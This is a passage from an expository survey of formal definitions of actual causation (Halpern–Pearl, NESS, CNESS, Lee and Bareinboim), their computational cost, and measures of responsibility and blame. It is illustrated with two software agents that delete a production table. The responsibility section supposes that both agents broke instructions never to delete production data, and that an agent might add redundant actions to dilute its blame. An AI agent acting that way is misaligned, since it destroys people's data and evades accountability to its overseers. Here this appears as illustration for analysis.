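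If any fact may be held fixed, everything counts as a cause. Suppose an analyst read the table before A deleted it. Then the statement "either the analyst read the table or the table still exists" is true. If we hold it fixed and suppose that the analyst did not read the table, then the table still exists, so the definition counts the reading as a cause of the loss. How well the general definition works therefore depends on the rule for which facts an investigator may hold fixed.

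The choice of framework can also change the verdict. Halpern and Pass describe Bob, who runs away from a bomb that he could have defused by entering a 100-digit code. In a causal model, entering the right code is an alternative to running, so his running away caused the explosion. In a possible-worlds framework with no "either–or" facts, the answer depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed. If he didn't know the code, his running away was not a cause, which seems more reasonable. With a one-digit code, though, the causal model's answer seems better.

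Possible worlds also allow backtracking, which interventions exclude. Suppose A and B both take their instructions from one schedule. We might then reason that if B had issued no command, the schedule would have been empty, so A would have issued none either and the table would have survived. B's command would therefore count as a cause. Halpern and Pass obtain this result for Billy's throw and show that it can be prevented by adding the background conditions, here the schedule, to the facts held fixed.

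### The choice of variables

A verdict under this approach holds only relative to a model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that the equations are objective once someone has chosen the variables, since the world determines what each intervention would do. But the choice of variables is partly subjective, and so are judgments of actual cause. Halpern welcomes debate about which model is better, though his definition does not determine which one is.

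Adding a single variable to a model can change which events count as causes. Suppose lightning (L) and a match (MD) both occurred and either was enough to start a forest fire, so that FF = L or MD and the cause is the pair. Halpern adds a variable M for the match's acting alone, with the equation M = MD and not L, and the fire's equation becomes FF = L or M. Since L is 1, M is 0. If we hold M at 0 and set L to 0, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself and the match is not even part of one. If we instead add three variables, for the lightning alone, the match alone and both together, the lightning and the match each become a separate cause.

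Halpern defends these results as a feature, arguing that a modeler who includes M cares whether the lightning was responsible. But adding M changes nothing about the fire, and the equations with M are those of late preemption, with M in place of SB. An investigator who wanted to blame the lightning would only have to add M to the model.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest rules that limit this freedom. One is that different variables should not stand for logically related events, because some interventions would then make no sense. M breaks this rule if it means only that the match fell and no lightning struck, since M = 1 and L = 1 would then be a contradiction. SA and SB do not break it, because both commands could succeed if somebody restored the table in between.

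Another suggestion is to check whether the verdict stops changing as a modeler adds variables, which would be a reason to trust it. If it kept alternating, a lawyer could fairly object to whichever model the other side had picked. Adding detail along an existing route, such as a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire, should not change the verdict, but adding SH and BH to the rock-throwing story does, because they introduce a new route by which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's. Halpern and Hitchcock leave open exactly when a verdict is stable.

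### Does the extra variable assume the answer?

Liu and Belle are suspicious of variables that specify whose action achieved the goal, which are what this approach needs most. When they add such variables to their example of the robot that picks up two objects, the definition identifies the first pickup. They find this unsurprising and say that it "seems cheating in some sense". They also doubt that the method extends to longer stories. If each rival is a sequence of actions and the sequences overlap in time, it is unclear how many such variables the model needs or what their equations should be.

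Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the model must contain a variable whose value depends on which rival was the cause. They consider this a strength, because people argue the same way in court. To show which of two gunmen killed the victim, a lawyer might present evidence that the fatal bullet entered from the left.

But a variable that distinguishes the rivals is not always enough. Suppose we record only whether the table was missing at 10:00:30 (G1) and at 10:02 (Gone), with G1 = DA and Gone = G1 or DB. G1 would have been 0 if B had been the one to delete the table. But if we remove A's command, the table still ends up missing, either because we hold G1 at its actual value of 1 or because B's command takes effect. The definition again identifies only the pair of commands. The model needs a variable on B's route that records where the route failed.

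Liu and Belle are therefore right that the modeler supplies the crucial information. This is legitimate if the information comes from evidence, which the server's log can provide here. If the log did not show whose command took effect, a modeler who wrote SB = 0 would be assuming the conclusion.

### Same equations, different judgments

Some pairs of cases have the same equations but prompt different judgments. In an example that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, an assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway, and the victim survives. The equation is that the victim survives if the assassin refrains or the bodyguard adds the antidote. The forest fire has the same equation, with lightning in place of the assassin's restraint and the match in place of the antidote.

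People readily say the match was a cause of the fire, but most deny that the antidote was a cause of the survival. No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can give both answers. The 2001 and 2005 versions count the antidote as a cause. The 2015 version counts it as part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint.

To repair this, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) combined the definition with a theory of what normally happens. In the version Halpern and Hitchcock present, every possible world gets a rank, with higher ranks for less normal worlds. A counterfactual world can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as the actual one.

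In their example, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him and he stays ill. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so without a ranking, all 100 omissions count as causes.

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned and none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him (what happened) | 2 |
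| One doctor is assigned and another treats him | 3 |

The assigned doctor's omission is a cause because the world in which that doctor treats the patient has rank 1, which is more normal than what happened. The other doctors' omissions are not causes because the worlds in which one of them treats the patient have rank 3.

Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking for the antidote works less well. They assign rank 1 to any world with either poison or antidote in the coffee but not both. The actual world (antidote only) and the world needed to make the antidote a cause (poison only) then have the same rank, so their rule still allows the antidote to count as a cause. To exclude it, they would have to rank poisoning as less normal than adding an antidote. In his 2015 paper, Halpern instead suggests that the two worlds are not comparable.

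Rankings can also create trouble for preemption. In the other bodyguard story, where the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added an antidote, all three versions count the antidote as a cause because they hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote. Halpern rules out that world as abnormal because it contradicts the story for the assassin to poison the coffee without an antidote. But showing that A caused the loss in the watchdog case requires a world where neither A nor the watchdog acts, which contradicts the watchdog's rule.

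Whether A's command remains a cause depends on the kind of norm we use. If deletions are unusual, the world in which nobody deletes anything is normal enough to consider. If the norm is that machines work properly, an idle watchdog is a malfunction, and we may have to exclude that world.

Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeler could defeat almost any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking, but reply that research on human judgment and legal practice limits the choice. They cite an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a department lets its administrative assistants take pens but forbids professors to do so. Participants were more likely to blame the resulting shortage on a professor who took a pen than on an assistant who did the same. This is good evidence that norms affect what people call a cause, but weaker evidence that norms should affect an investigator's finding,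 since the pens ran out in the same way whatever the policy was.

### When the outcome depends on chance

Halpern and Pearl designed their definition for models in which the equations fix every outcome. In *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, Fenton-Glynn (2016) argues that the approach extends naturally to outcomes that depend on chance, which many scientific theories involve.

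Preemption is also a problem when a cause is judged by whether it raises the chance of its effect. Suppose that A's command works half the time, and that a watchdog, which acts only if A has issued no command, works nine times out of ten. A's command lowers the chance of losing the table from 90% to 50%, but if it works, it still caused the loss. Holding the watchdog's inaction fixed reveals the command's contribution, because the command then raises the chance of loss from zero to 50%.

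### The cost of checking a cause

A model with n other variables has 2ⁿ possible sets of variables to hold fixed. The database has eight if we leave out the outcome, and a model with 30 other variables has more than a billion. Researchers classify such problems by difficulty into complexity classes. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. A "complete" problem is as hard as any in its class.

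| Version | Difficulty of deciding whether given events are a cause |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2005 | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | D₁ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete for a single event |

Under the 2015 version, checking AC2 is an NP problem because, given the right held-fixed set and alternative values, we only have to solve the equations once. Checking AC3 is a co-NP problem, since a smaller cause would quickly prove that the candidate is not minimal. D₁ᴾ is the class of problems that combine one question of each kind. The earlier versions are one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy because of the second part of AC2. Even after we guess the right held-fixed set, we still have to rule out exponentially many ways of resetting the other variables. Minimality adds no difficulty under the 2001 version, where every cause is a single event, but Halpern showed in 2008 that a cause under the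 2005 version can include more than one event.

Halpern's proof that the problem is hard turns a logic puzzle into a question about causes. Take a formula with variables X₁ to Xₙ, and ask whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes it true. Then build this model:

- X₀ is 0 in the actual context.
- Each of X₁ to Xₙ copies X₀, so they are all 0 too.
- Y is 1 if X₀ is 1 and the formula is true. Y is therefore 0.

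To test whether X₀ = 0 caused Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1. Every variable we hold fixed stays at 0, and the others become 1. Choosing which variables to hold fixed is therefore the same as choosing an assignment, and X₀ = 0 is a cause exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Nobody knows a fast method for deciding whether any given formula has such an assignment, so nobody knows one for answering every question about causes.

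Confirming a cause can be much easier than ruling one out. An investigator who suspects A and has noticed that B's command failed needs only one calculation to confirm A. Ruling out B requires excluding every set of variables that could be held fixed, either one at a time or with an argument that covers them all, as we could do for the small database model.

### Searching for every cause

Finding causes is harder still when no candidate is given. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, report that earlier solvers were generally limited to finding one cause in models with two-valued variables and known equations. Their approximate method tries small interventions first, then extends the most promising ones. It needs only a way to check whether an intervention prevents the outcome and a score for how close it came, so it can also handle simulators, random processes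 and variables with many values. The user has to design the score for each problem, and the search may miss causes.

Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, presented an algorithm that finds every cause under the 2015 version and proved that it returns nothing else. The algorithm, called TrAC, works backward from the outcome:

1. Compute which combinations of values are compatible with the outcome's not occurring.
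2. Generate sets of variables to intervene on, starting from the outcome and repeatedly replacing variables with their direct causes.
3. Split each set in every possible way into a candidate cause and a held-fixed set, and check each split against the combinations from step 1.
4. Discard every candidate that contains a smaller one.

For the rock-throwing story, TrAC returns Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit. In the worst case, the number of checks grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that can influence the outcome, because each can belong to the candidate cause, to the held-fixed set or to neither. With 14 variables, that is about 4.8 million checks.

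Woydt and colleagues tested TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 two-valued variables. It completed all of them on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory and was typically more than ten times as fast as a brute-force search, though slower than solvers that look for only one cause. In the denser models with at least ten variables, shortcuts let TrAC skip more than 97% of the sets on average. At 16 variables it ran out of memory. Each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so a larger machine would not help much. An investigator with a long log would have to reduce it to about a dozen relevant events before using TrAC, and that reduction is a modeling choice.

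Urbaniak and colleagues sample held-fixed sets at random instead of searching them exhaustively. Their method gives each candidate a graded score based on how often changing it matters across the sampled sets. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. In a simplified version for the database, we change DA and hold fixed a randomly chosen set from the eight that DB, SA and SB can form. The table survives with the two sets that include SB but not SA. If we change DB instead, the table is lost whichever set we hold fixed.

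Sampling works well here because useful sets are common. But if A's command had ten independent backups, the investigator would have to hold all ten failures fixed, and fewer than one random set in a thousand would include them all. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, finding such a rare set by sampling can take as much computation as checking every set.

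## Checking sufficiency and a completed causal path

Another approach starts with the conditions that actually held, rather than by removing A's command as the but-for test and its repairs all do. We then check whether those conditions were enough to bring about the loss, and whether A's command was a necessary part of them. The approach comes from tort law, where courts had to deal with duplicated causes.

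### Two fires

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that joined another fire of unknown origin. Together they burned the plaintiff's property, which either fire would have destroyed alone. The railroad would not have been liable under the but-for test, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court held it liable, reasoning that two wrongdoers should not both escape liability by blaming each other.

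The Restatement (Third) of Torts otherwise applies the but-for test, but it makes an exception when each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, and treats each act as a factual cause. This rule covers the cleanup job that deletes any flagged table, since either A's flag or B's flag alone would have caused the loss at 10:00. It does not cover the two deletion commands, because B's would have taken effect a minute later.

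In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that needs no special rule. Under his NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the event. In the railroad's case, the set might contain the railroad's fire, the wind and the dry ground. The wind and dry ground would not have been enough without the fire, so the railroad's fire is a cause. The other fire is also a cause because it is a necessary part of a different sufficient set.

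Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, explains that Wright means causal sufficiency, which runs only from cause to effect. Suppose a monitor sends an alert whenever the table disappears and at no other time. We can infer from the alert that the table is gone, but the alert did not make it disappear. Wright is skeptical of attempts to build formal theories on causal models, but Beckers replies that the equations in a causal model have the same direction as Wright's causal laws, so they can express his test.

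### A chain of sufficient sets

In Beckers's version, C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if there is a set of conditions W that meets these requirements:

- C = c and all the conditions in W actually held.
- C = c and W together guarantee E = e under the equation for E, whatever values the other variables take.
- W alone does not guarantee it.

C = c is a NESS cause of E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

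The chain for A's command has two links. DA = 1 is enough for SA = 1, because SA = DA. SA = 1 is enough for Gone = 1, because Gone = SA or SB. A's command is therefore a cause.

In the short model, Gone = DA or DB, B's command looks as much like a cause as A's, because DB = 1 is enough for the loss on its own. In the fuller model, B's command can affect the table only through SB, where SB = DB and not SA. Because A succeeded, SB is 0 whatever B does. B's command is therefore not a necessary element of any sufficient set, so no causal chain connects it to the loss.

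Lewis describes Billy's throw in a similar way in *Causation As Influence*. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have struck the intact bottle, but her throw prevented that step. An investigator can often look for such a missing step in a log without replaying anything.

### Where the NESS test fails

The test can miss a contribution. Dyrkolbotn applies it to the poisoning in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. Adding Jane's dose never makes a set sufficient, because any set with Julie's dose is already sufficient and Jane's half is too little without it, so only Julie counts as a cause. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, Jane's half would have guaranteed a lethal total whichever dose Julie gave, and Jane would count as well. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on options that Julie did not take.

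Describing the conditions more loosely would solve this problem. If the set may include the fact that Julie gave at least half a dose, Jane's half becomes necessary. But someone then has to decide which descriptions to allow.

Tracing chains can also count too many events as causes. Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation* (2017), discuss an example by McDermott in which a dog bites a right-handed terrorist's right hand, so he detonates his bomb with his left. The bite led him to use his left hand, which set off the bomb. The NESS test therefore counts the bite as a cause of the explosion, though he would have set off the bomb anyway. It counts the scheduler's redirection as a cause of the table's loss for the same reason.

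Beckers identifies a stranger result that also arises in the fuller model of the database. Suppose A had issued no command and B had deleted the table. B's command would have succeeded only because SA was 0, and SA would have been 0 because A did nothing. A's inaction would then be a NESS cause of the loss.

### Dependence and production

The dog bite and the redirection each start a chain that leads to the outcome, but neither affects whether it occurs. In 2004 Ned Hall argued that there are two concepts of causation. An outcome *depends* on an event if it would not have occurred without that event. An event *produces* an outcome if it brings the outcome about through a chain of intermediate steps.

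In preemption, a cause produces an effect that does not depend on it. A's command produced the loss, but the table would have disappeared without it. An effect can also depend on something that did not produce it, as in what philosophers call double prevention. In the earlier case, A deletes the table, an administrator destroys the only archived copy, and a restore job fails because it has no copy to use. The job would have restored the table if the administrator had not destroyed the copy, but the administrator only stopped the job from undoing the loss.

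Hall allowed only events that occurred as links in a productive chain, not absences. Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* (2018), repeat an example of his that shows the cost. Suppose an outcome E occurs if C and D both do, so that E = C and D. D then produces E. A closer look reveals that C would also have triggered a blocker, K, if D had not prevented it:

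- K = C and not D
- E = C and not K

E still occurs exactly when C and D do. But the chain from D to E now runs through the absence of K, so D no longer produces E in Hall's sense. Hall concluded that production depends on the level of detail, and he later abandoned the view that there are two concepts. Beckers and Vennekens instead accept absences as links, which makes D a producer in both models.

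### Using the time of the loss

Beckers and Vennekens treat dependence as sufficient for causation and production as necessary. Under their definition, C caused E if it meets two conditions:

1. C produced E. This requires a chain of direct NESS causes in which the conditions for each step were in place by the time that step occurred.
2. If C had not occurred, its absence would not have produced E.

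The timing lets them use the short model, Gone = DA or DB. A's command came in time to produce the loss, but B issued its command at 10:01, after the table had disappeared at 10:00. If A had done nothing, its inaction would not have produced the loss, because B's command is enough whatever A does. A's command is therefore the only cause.

The definition also handles the two flags well. It counts both as causes because both were in place when the cleanup job ran, whereas Batusov and Soutchanski's method counts only A's flag.

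Timing is a less reliable guide to preemption when one of the candidate causes is an absence. In one bodyguard story, an assassin decides not to poison the victim's coffee, and a bodyguard then adds an antidote anyway. Beckers and Vennekens conclude, in line with the usual judgment, that the antidote did not cause the victim's survival, because the coffee was already safe. But if the bodyguard had added the antidote before the assassin changed his mind, their rule would count the antidote as the cause and the assassin's restraint as the preempted backup. The order seems irrelevant, since there was never any poison in the coffee.

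Their definition also depends on avoiding Halpern and Pearl's model of the rock throwing. They object to its equation BH = BT and not SH because Suzy's rock is not part of the mechanism that carries Billy's rock to its target. The fuller model of the database has the same form. In that model, A's inaction would have produced the loss by letting B's command succeed, so A's command fails the second condition even with the timing included.

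Lee and Bareinboim report that Beckers and Vennekens's definition wrongly denies that Suzy's throw was a cause, while Beckers and Vennekens report that it gives the right answer. These results only appear to conflict, because Lee and Bareinboim apply a version of the definition without timing to Halpern and Pearl's model, while Beckers and Vennekens use timing and a model in which the two throws do not interact.

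### Comparing the paths

Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, gives the right answer in the fuller model without using times. Under CNESS, an event is a cause of an outcome if it meets two conditions. First, the event is a NESS cause of the outcome along some path. Second, at least one alternative to the event would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path, or along any shorter path that uses only variables from it.

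A's command leads to the loss through SA. If A had done nothing, the chain to the loss would have needed SB as well, which is not on the original path. A's command therefore made a difference to how the table disappeared, so it is a cause under CNESS. B's command fails at the first step because it is not a NESS cause.

Beckers designed CNESS to handle early preemption too. In Hitchcock's example, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot causes the death directly, whereas his not shooting would have caused it through the supervisor. Because these paths differ, the trainee's shot is a cause under CNESS.

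By the same reasoning, switches count as causes again, as Lee and Bareinboim point out. The scheduler's redirection leads to the loss through A's deletion, and without the redirection the loss would have come through B's. CNESS requires only that the paths differ, so the redirection counts as a cause even though a switch only selects the path.

The later definition in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) has the same problem. It counts an event as a cause if the outcome depends on it in some simplified version of the model. Lee and Bareinboim simplify the model of the switch by cutting the link from the unused route to the outcome. In the simplified model, the outcome might or might not occur if the switch is in the other position, so the definition counts the switch as a cause.

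### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's own definition combines dependence and production. To test whether X = x caused Y = y, we choose an alternative value x′ for X and a set W of other variables that we may also change. W can include only variables that would keep their actual values if we changed X alone. X = x is a cause if some choice meets three conditions:

- **C1, dependence.** Setting X to x′ and the variables in W to chosen values changes the outcome, and no smaller group of these variables could change it.
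- **C2, production.** There is a path from X to Y on which every intermediate variable changes value and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- **C3, asymmetry.** In the situation where X has the value x′, that value does not meet C1 and C2 for the same outcome.

For Suzy and Billy, the equations are SH = ST, BH = BT and not SH, and WB = SH or BH. Both throw, so ST, BT, SH and WB are 1 and BH is 0. The test of Suzy's throw goes as follows:

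1. Set ST to 0. SH changes to 0 and BH to 1, so neither can be in W. Billy's throw, BT, does not change, so it can.
2. Set BT to 0 as well. Neither rock hits and the window survives. Removing only one of the throws would not have saved it, so C1 holds.
3. Follow the path from ST through SH to WB. SH changes from 1 to 0.
4. Check that Suzy's hit is itself a cause. If we set SH and BT to 0, the window survives, and neither change is enough alone. The hit leads directly to the breakage, so there are no further steps to check. Without the hit, Billy's rock would have broken the window, but restoring Suzy's hit could not save it, so C3 holds for the hit. C2 therefore holds for the throw.
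5. Suppose that Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had broken the window. For her not throwing to meet C1, there would have to be a way to save the window by making her throw. Her throw always breaks it, so C3 holds.

Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw meets C1, since the window does not break if we set BT and SH to 0. But the only path from his throw to the breaking runs through BH, which is 0 because his rock did not hit the window. BH would still be 0 without his throw, so no intermediate step changes and C2 fails. B's command to delete the missing table also fails C2, because SB is 0 with or without it.

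Halpern's definition disables the backup by holding Billy's miss fixed, while Lee and Bareinboim's does so by removing his throw. As in the defused history, removal doesn't distinguish the two throws, so their definition needs the completed path to do that.

The restriction on W excludes the scheduler's redirection, because changing the redirection changes what both agents do. W therefore has to be empty. With W empty, the table still disappears, so C1 fails.

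C3 is needed when the two routes can fail independently. Let OA and OB stand for A's and B's being online, with both equal to 1, and let the table disappear if the job goes to an agent that is online:

Gone = (R and OA) or (not R and OB)

The redirection now meets C1, because the table survives if we cancel the redirection and take B offline. It meets C2 because it leads directly to the outcome. But if the job had gone to B, we could have saved the table by redirecting the job to A and taking A offline. Both positions of the switch meet C1 and C2, so C3 rules out the redirection.

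In cases of overdetermination, each flag is a cause on its own under the definition. B's flag does not depend on A's, so we may remove both, and the table survives. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the cause is instead the pair of flags.

Lee and Bareinboim also timed the check on random models with two-valued variables. When each variable had at most three direct causes, the median time for a 20-variable model was less than a second. Their programs for Halpern's 2015 definition, Beckers and Vennekens's definition, and CNESS all exceeded a ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. If the number of direct causes and the length of the longest path stay fixed, the time grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. This guarantee would be of little use for a long log in which each action depends on the previous one, because such a log has long paths.

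### The verdicts side by side

The following table shows whether each definition counts the event as a cause. Late preemption is tested in the fuller model except where noted.

| Definition | Scheduler's redirection (switch) | A's command, B a minute behind (late preemption) | A's flag, B's also set (overdetermination) | A's command, B a watchdog (early preemption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual judgment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
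| Halpern (2015) | Yes | Yes | Part of a joint cause | Yes |
| NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens, without timing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Beckers and Vennekens, with timing and the short model | No | Yes | Yes | No, if the watchdog is certain to work |
| CNESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beckers (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lee and Bareinboim | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Lee and Bareinboim say their definition is the first for standard causal models to get the first three cases right. This claim is compatible with Beckers and Vennekens's results, which rely on timing, an addition to the standard framework. In the last column, each definition gives the same result for the watchdog as for the switch because the two cases have the same equations.

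### Is the watchdog a backup or a switch?

Halpern and Pearl accept that a switch can be a cause. Their defense, quoted in Beckers and Vennekens (2012), *Counterfactual dependency and actual causation in CP-logic and structural models*, uses the example of an engineer who sends a train down one of two tracks to the same destination. They argue that causal models "earn their value in abnormal circumstances", such as a broken track. A modeler who gives each track its own equation allows for one failing while the other works. In that model, it isn't odd to call the switch a cause of the arrival.

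A modeler who wants to rule this out can use a single variable for the track, with the values "left" and "right". ILLC's *January Project 2024 Responses to overdetermination* (2024), a set of course slides, compares the two models. With one variable, the train arrives whether the value is "left" or "right", and there is no second track to hold fixed, so the switch is not a cause. On this view, A's command caused the loss because A and the watchdog are separate mechanisms, and we can suppose that both stay idle.

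Halpern and Hitchcock offer another reason to reject the model with two track variables: a train cannot be on both tracks at once. Beckers and Vennekens reply in their 2017 paper that this is a fact of physics, not logic. The objection also doesn't apply to the dog bite, since a person can press a detonator with both hands, or to the scheduler, which could send the job to both agents.

Beckers and Vennekens think the two cases differ only in how reliable the backup is. People assume a railway track will work but an assassin might miss or lose his nerve. If the model leaves open whether the supervisor would have hit the victim, the death possibly depended on the trainee's shot, and the shot counts as a cause. If the supervisor was certain to succeed, they accept that the trainee's shot was not a cause. To make this more plausible, they imagine the trainee at a railway switch, with the victim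 tied to the track beyond the point where the two routes rejoin. The train kills the victim on either route, and flipping the switch does not seem to be a cause of death.

The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the trainee who shoots fires the bullet that kills, while the trainee at the switch only chooses the route of a train that was already coming. That difference remains even if the supervisor never misses. In the watchdog case, one advantage of the reliability criterion is that an engineer can test it. But the criterion also makes A's role in the loss depend on the quality of a program that did nothing that day. If the engineer finds a bug that would have stopped the watchdog from deleting the table, A's command becomes a cause, although nothing about the deletion has changed.

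Lee and Bareinboim treat early preemption as a switch because the backup's withdrawal is a mechanical consequence of the first agent's action. Removing A's command changes both A's deletion and the watchdog's inaction, so nothing independent is left to vary. The table disappears either way, and C1 fails. Halpern's definition counts A's command as a cause only because it lets us hold the watchdog's inaction fixed after removing the command that explains that inaction.

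Their verdict depends on how much of the watchdog the model includes. Their equation for Billy contains a background factor for whether he would throw at all, but they leave this factor exogenous, so it cannot be in W. Suppose we make it an ordinary variable, OB, for whether B is online. The watchdog's equation becomes DB = OB and not DA, and the equation for B's deletion in the scheduler case becomes TB = OB and not R. We can do the same for A, with SA = DA and OA in the watchdog case and TA = R and OA in the scheduler case. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm then gives these results:

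| Variables added | A's command, with B as watchdog | Scheduler's redirection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| OB | Cause | Cause |
| OA and OB | Not a cause | Not a cause |

With OB alone, we can take B offline and make the loss depend on A's command, but no similar change makes the loss depend on A's inaction. Adding OA restores the symmetry, and C3 fails, even though the deletion is the same in each row.

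Beckers and Vennekens raised the same objection to a 2007 proposal by Hall, which models early preemption with an extra variable that can turn the backup off. Adding such a variable for the other track or the terrorist's right hand would turn any switch into a case of preemption. Andreas and Günther also rely on a variable for the backup's readiness. In *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?*, Beckers shows that their definition also wrongly implies that Suzy's throw caused Billy's in the rock-throwing example, although the two threw independently.

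None of these definitions uses the fact that A did the deleting and the scheduler only chose who would. An investigator can see this in the log, which records the deletion under A. But to include it in a definition, the modeler would have to mark some links as deleting and others as only assigning the work, which is nearly the same distinction the definition was supposed to provide.

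## From causal finding to responsibility

The log shows that A deleted the customer table, but an investigator usually also wants to know how much the loss depended on A's command, whether A or anyone else could have prevented it, and whether anybody deserves blame. The answer to one of these questions may count against an agent even if the answer to another is in its favor.

Suppose A and B were both instructed never to delete production data, and both issued a command to do so anyway, a minute apart. A's command caused the loss, although it fails the but-for test, and B's caused nothing. Since neither agent knew about the other, only luck determined whose command caused the loss, and it is hard to argue that B behaved any better.

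| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Did its command cause the loss? | Yes | No |
| Would the table have survived without its command? | No | No |
| Could it have saved the table on its own? | No, because B would have deleted it | No, because it was already gone |
| Did it break its instructions? | Yes | Yes |

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, start from three conditions for holding a person responsible: the person can plan and act intentionally, a causal link connects the person's action to the outcome, and the person could have acted otherwise. B lacks the causal link, at least on the usual view that a preempted backup is not a cause. They assume that software meets the condition about intention, to avoid the separate dispute over whether it does.

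One response is to hold B responsible for taking a risk rather than for the loss. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues observe in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* that most formal definitions assign responsibility for an event only if it happens. They object that this is too narrow, and treat risk-taking as something a person can be responsible for in itself. B took the same risk with the table as A did, regardless of the outcome.

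### How much the outcome depended on one action

Causation is all or nothing, so it can't separate a voter in a landslide from a voter in a close race. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility that can. If an event is not a cause of the outcome, its degree is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is:

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of variables whose actual values we have to change before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive, so k = 0 and each has degree of responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters have to switch sides before any of the remaining six becomes decisive, so k = 5 and each of the eleven has degree 1/6. After a 1001–0 win, the degree is 1/501.

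These numbers lie between 0 and 1, but they are not probabilities. They are also not shares of a fixed total, since the degrees of the six supporters in the close election add up to 6.

Halpern concedes that the definition is "naive", and his examples with blocks of votes show why. Suppose one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. If voters may split their blocks, the voter with three has degree of responsibility 1/2, because one change (the other voter splitting 4–4) makes the smaller block decisive. The degree would still be 1/2 if the smaller block had one vote and the larger had a thousand. If voters may not split their blocks, the voter with the smaller block isn't a cause of the win.

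Weighting each variable would help, but somebody has to choose the weights. Halpern also considers counting how many changes make an event decisive. Of the eight ways the larger voter could have voted differently, three make the smaller block decisive, so the smaller voter's degree of responsibility would be 3/8. Halpern mentions a steeper scale as well, in which the degree is 1/2ᵏ.

### Two ways of counting

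The original measure counts only variables whose values we change. Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause lets an investigator hold variables only at their actual values, so it leaves no such changes to count. Woydt and colleagues therefore use a later measure of Halpern's, which is 1 divided by the total number of variables in the cause and the held-fixed set.

The two measures agree about votes. In the 11–0 election, the smallest set of votes that could have changed the result has six members and nothing needs to stay fixed, so each vote again gets 1/6. The measures also agree about the two flags, either of which is enough to make the cleanup job delete the table. The original measure requires one change (removing the other flag), and the later one counts two flags in the cause, so both give 1/2.

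They disagree about preemption. Recall that A's command becomes decisive when we hold the failure of B's command (SB = 0) fixed.

- SB = 0 is what actually happened, so holding it fixed changes nothing. The original measure has k = 0 and gives A degree 1.
- The later measure counts one variable in the cause (DA) and one held fixed (SB), so it gives A degree 1/2.

Degree 1 is surprising for an event that fails the but-for test. Halpern notices the same thing about Suzy's throw and suggests a solution. If we treat the situation in which B's command fails for no reason as too abnormal to consider, we have to remove the command instead. That adds one change, so the original measure falls to 1/2 and agrees with the later one.

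With a watchdog, there is no command to remove. A's degree of responsibility depends on whether we allow the situation in which the watchdog stays idle for no reason. If we allow it, A has degree 1, or 1/2 under the later measure. If we exclude it, A has degree 0 because it no longer counts as a cause.

The gap between the original and later measures widens as backups are added. Suppose ten other agents had each queued a deletion for 10:01, with a separate variable for each failure. The original measure still gives A degree 1, since all ten backups did in fact fail. The later measure gives 1/11. But if the modeler adds one variable for "some backup succeeded" and routes all ten through it, we need to hold only that variable fixed, and A's degree rises to 1/2 even though the deletion is the same. An investigator who reports a degree of responsibility should therefore also report the model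 and the counting rule.

An agent might even add redundant actions to lower its degree of responsibility. If A sets three flags on the table and any one of them is enough, each flag has degree 1/3, whereas a single flag would have had degree 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed a family of measures under which an agent can't lower its degree by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. The measures also take into account how many different causes of the outcome an agent took part in.

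### Blame and what the agent knew

When we assign a degree of responsibility, we assume that we know all the facts. The agent did not know them when it acted, so Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility. To calculate it, we consider each situation the agent thought possible before acting and find its degree of responsibility there, given that it performs the action. We then average these degrees, weighted by the probability of each situation.

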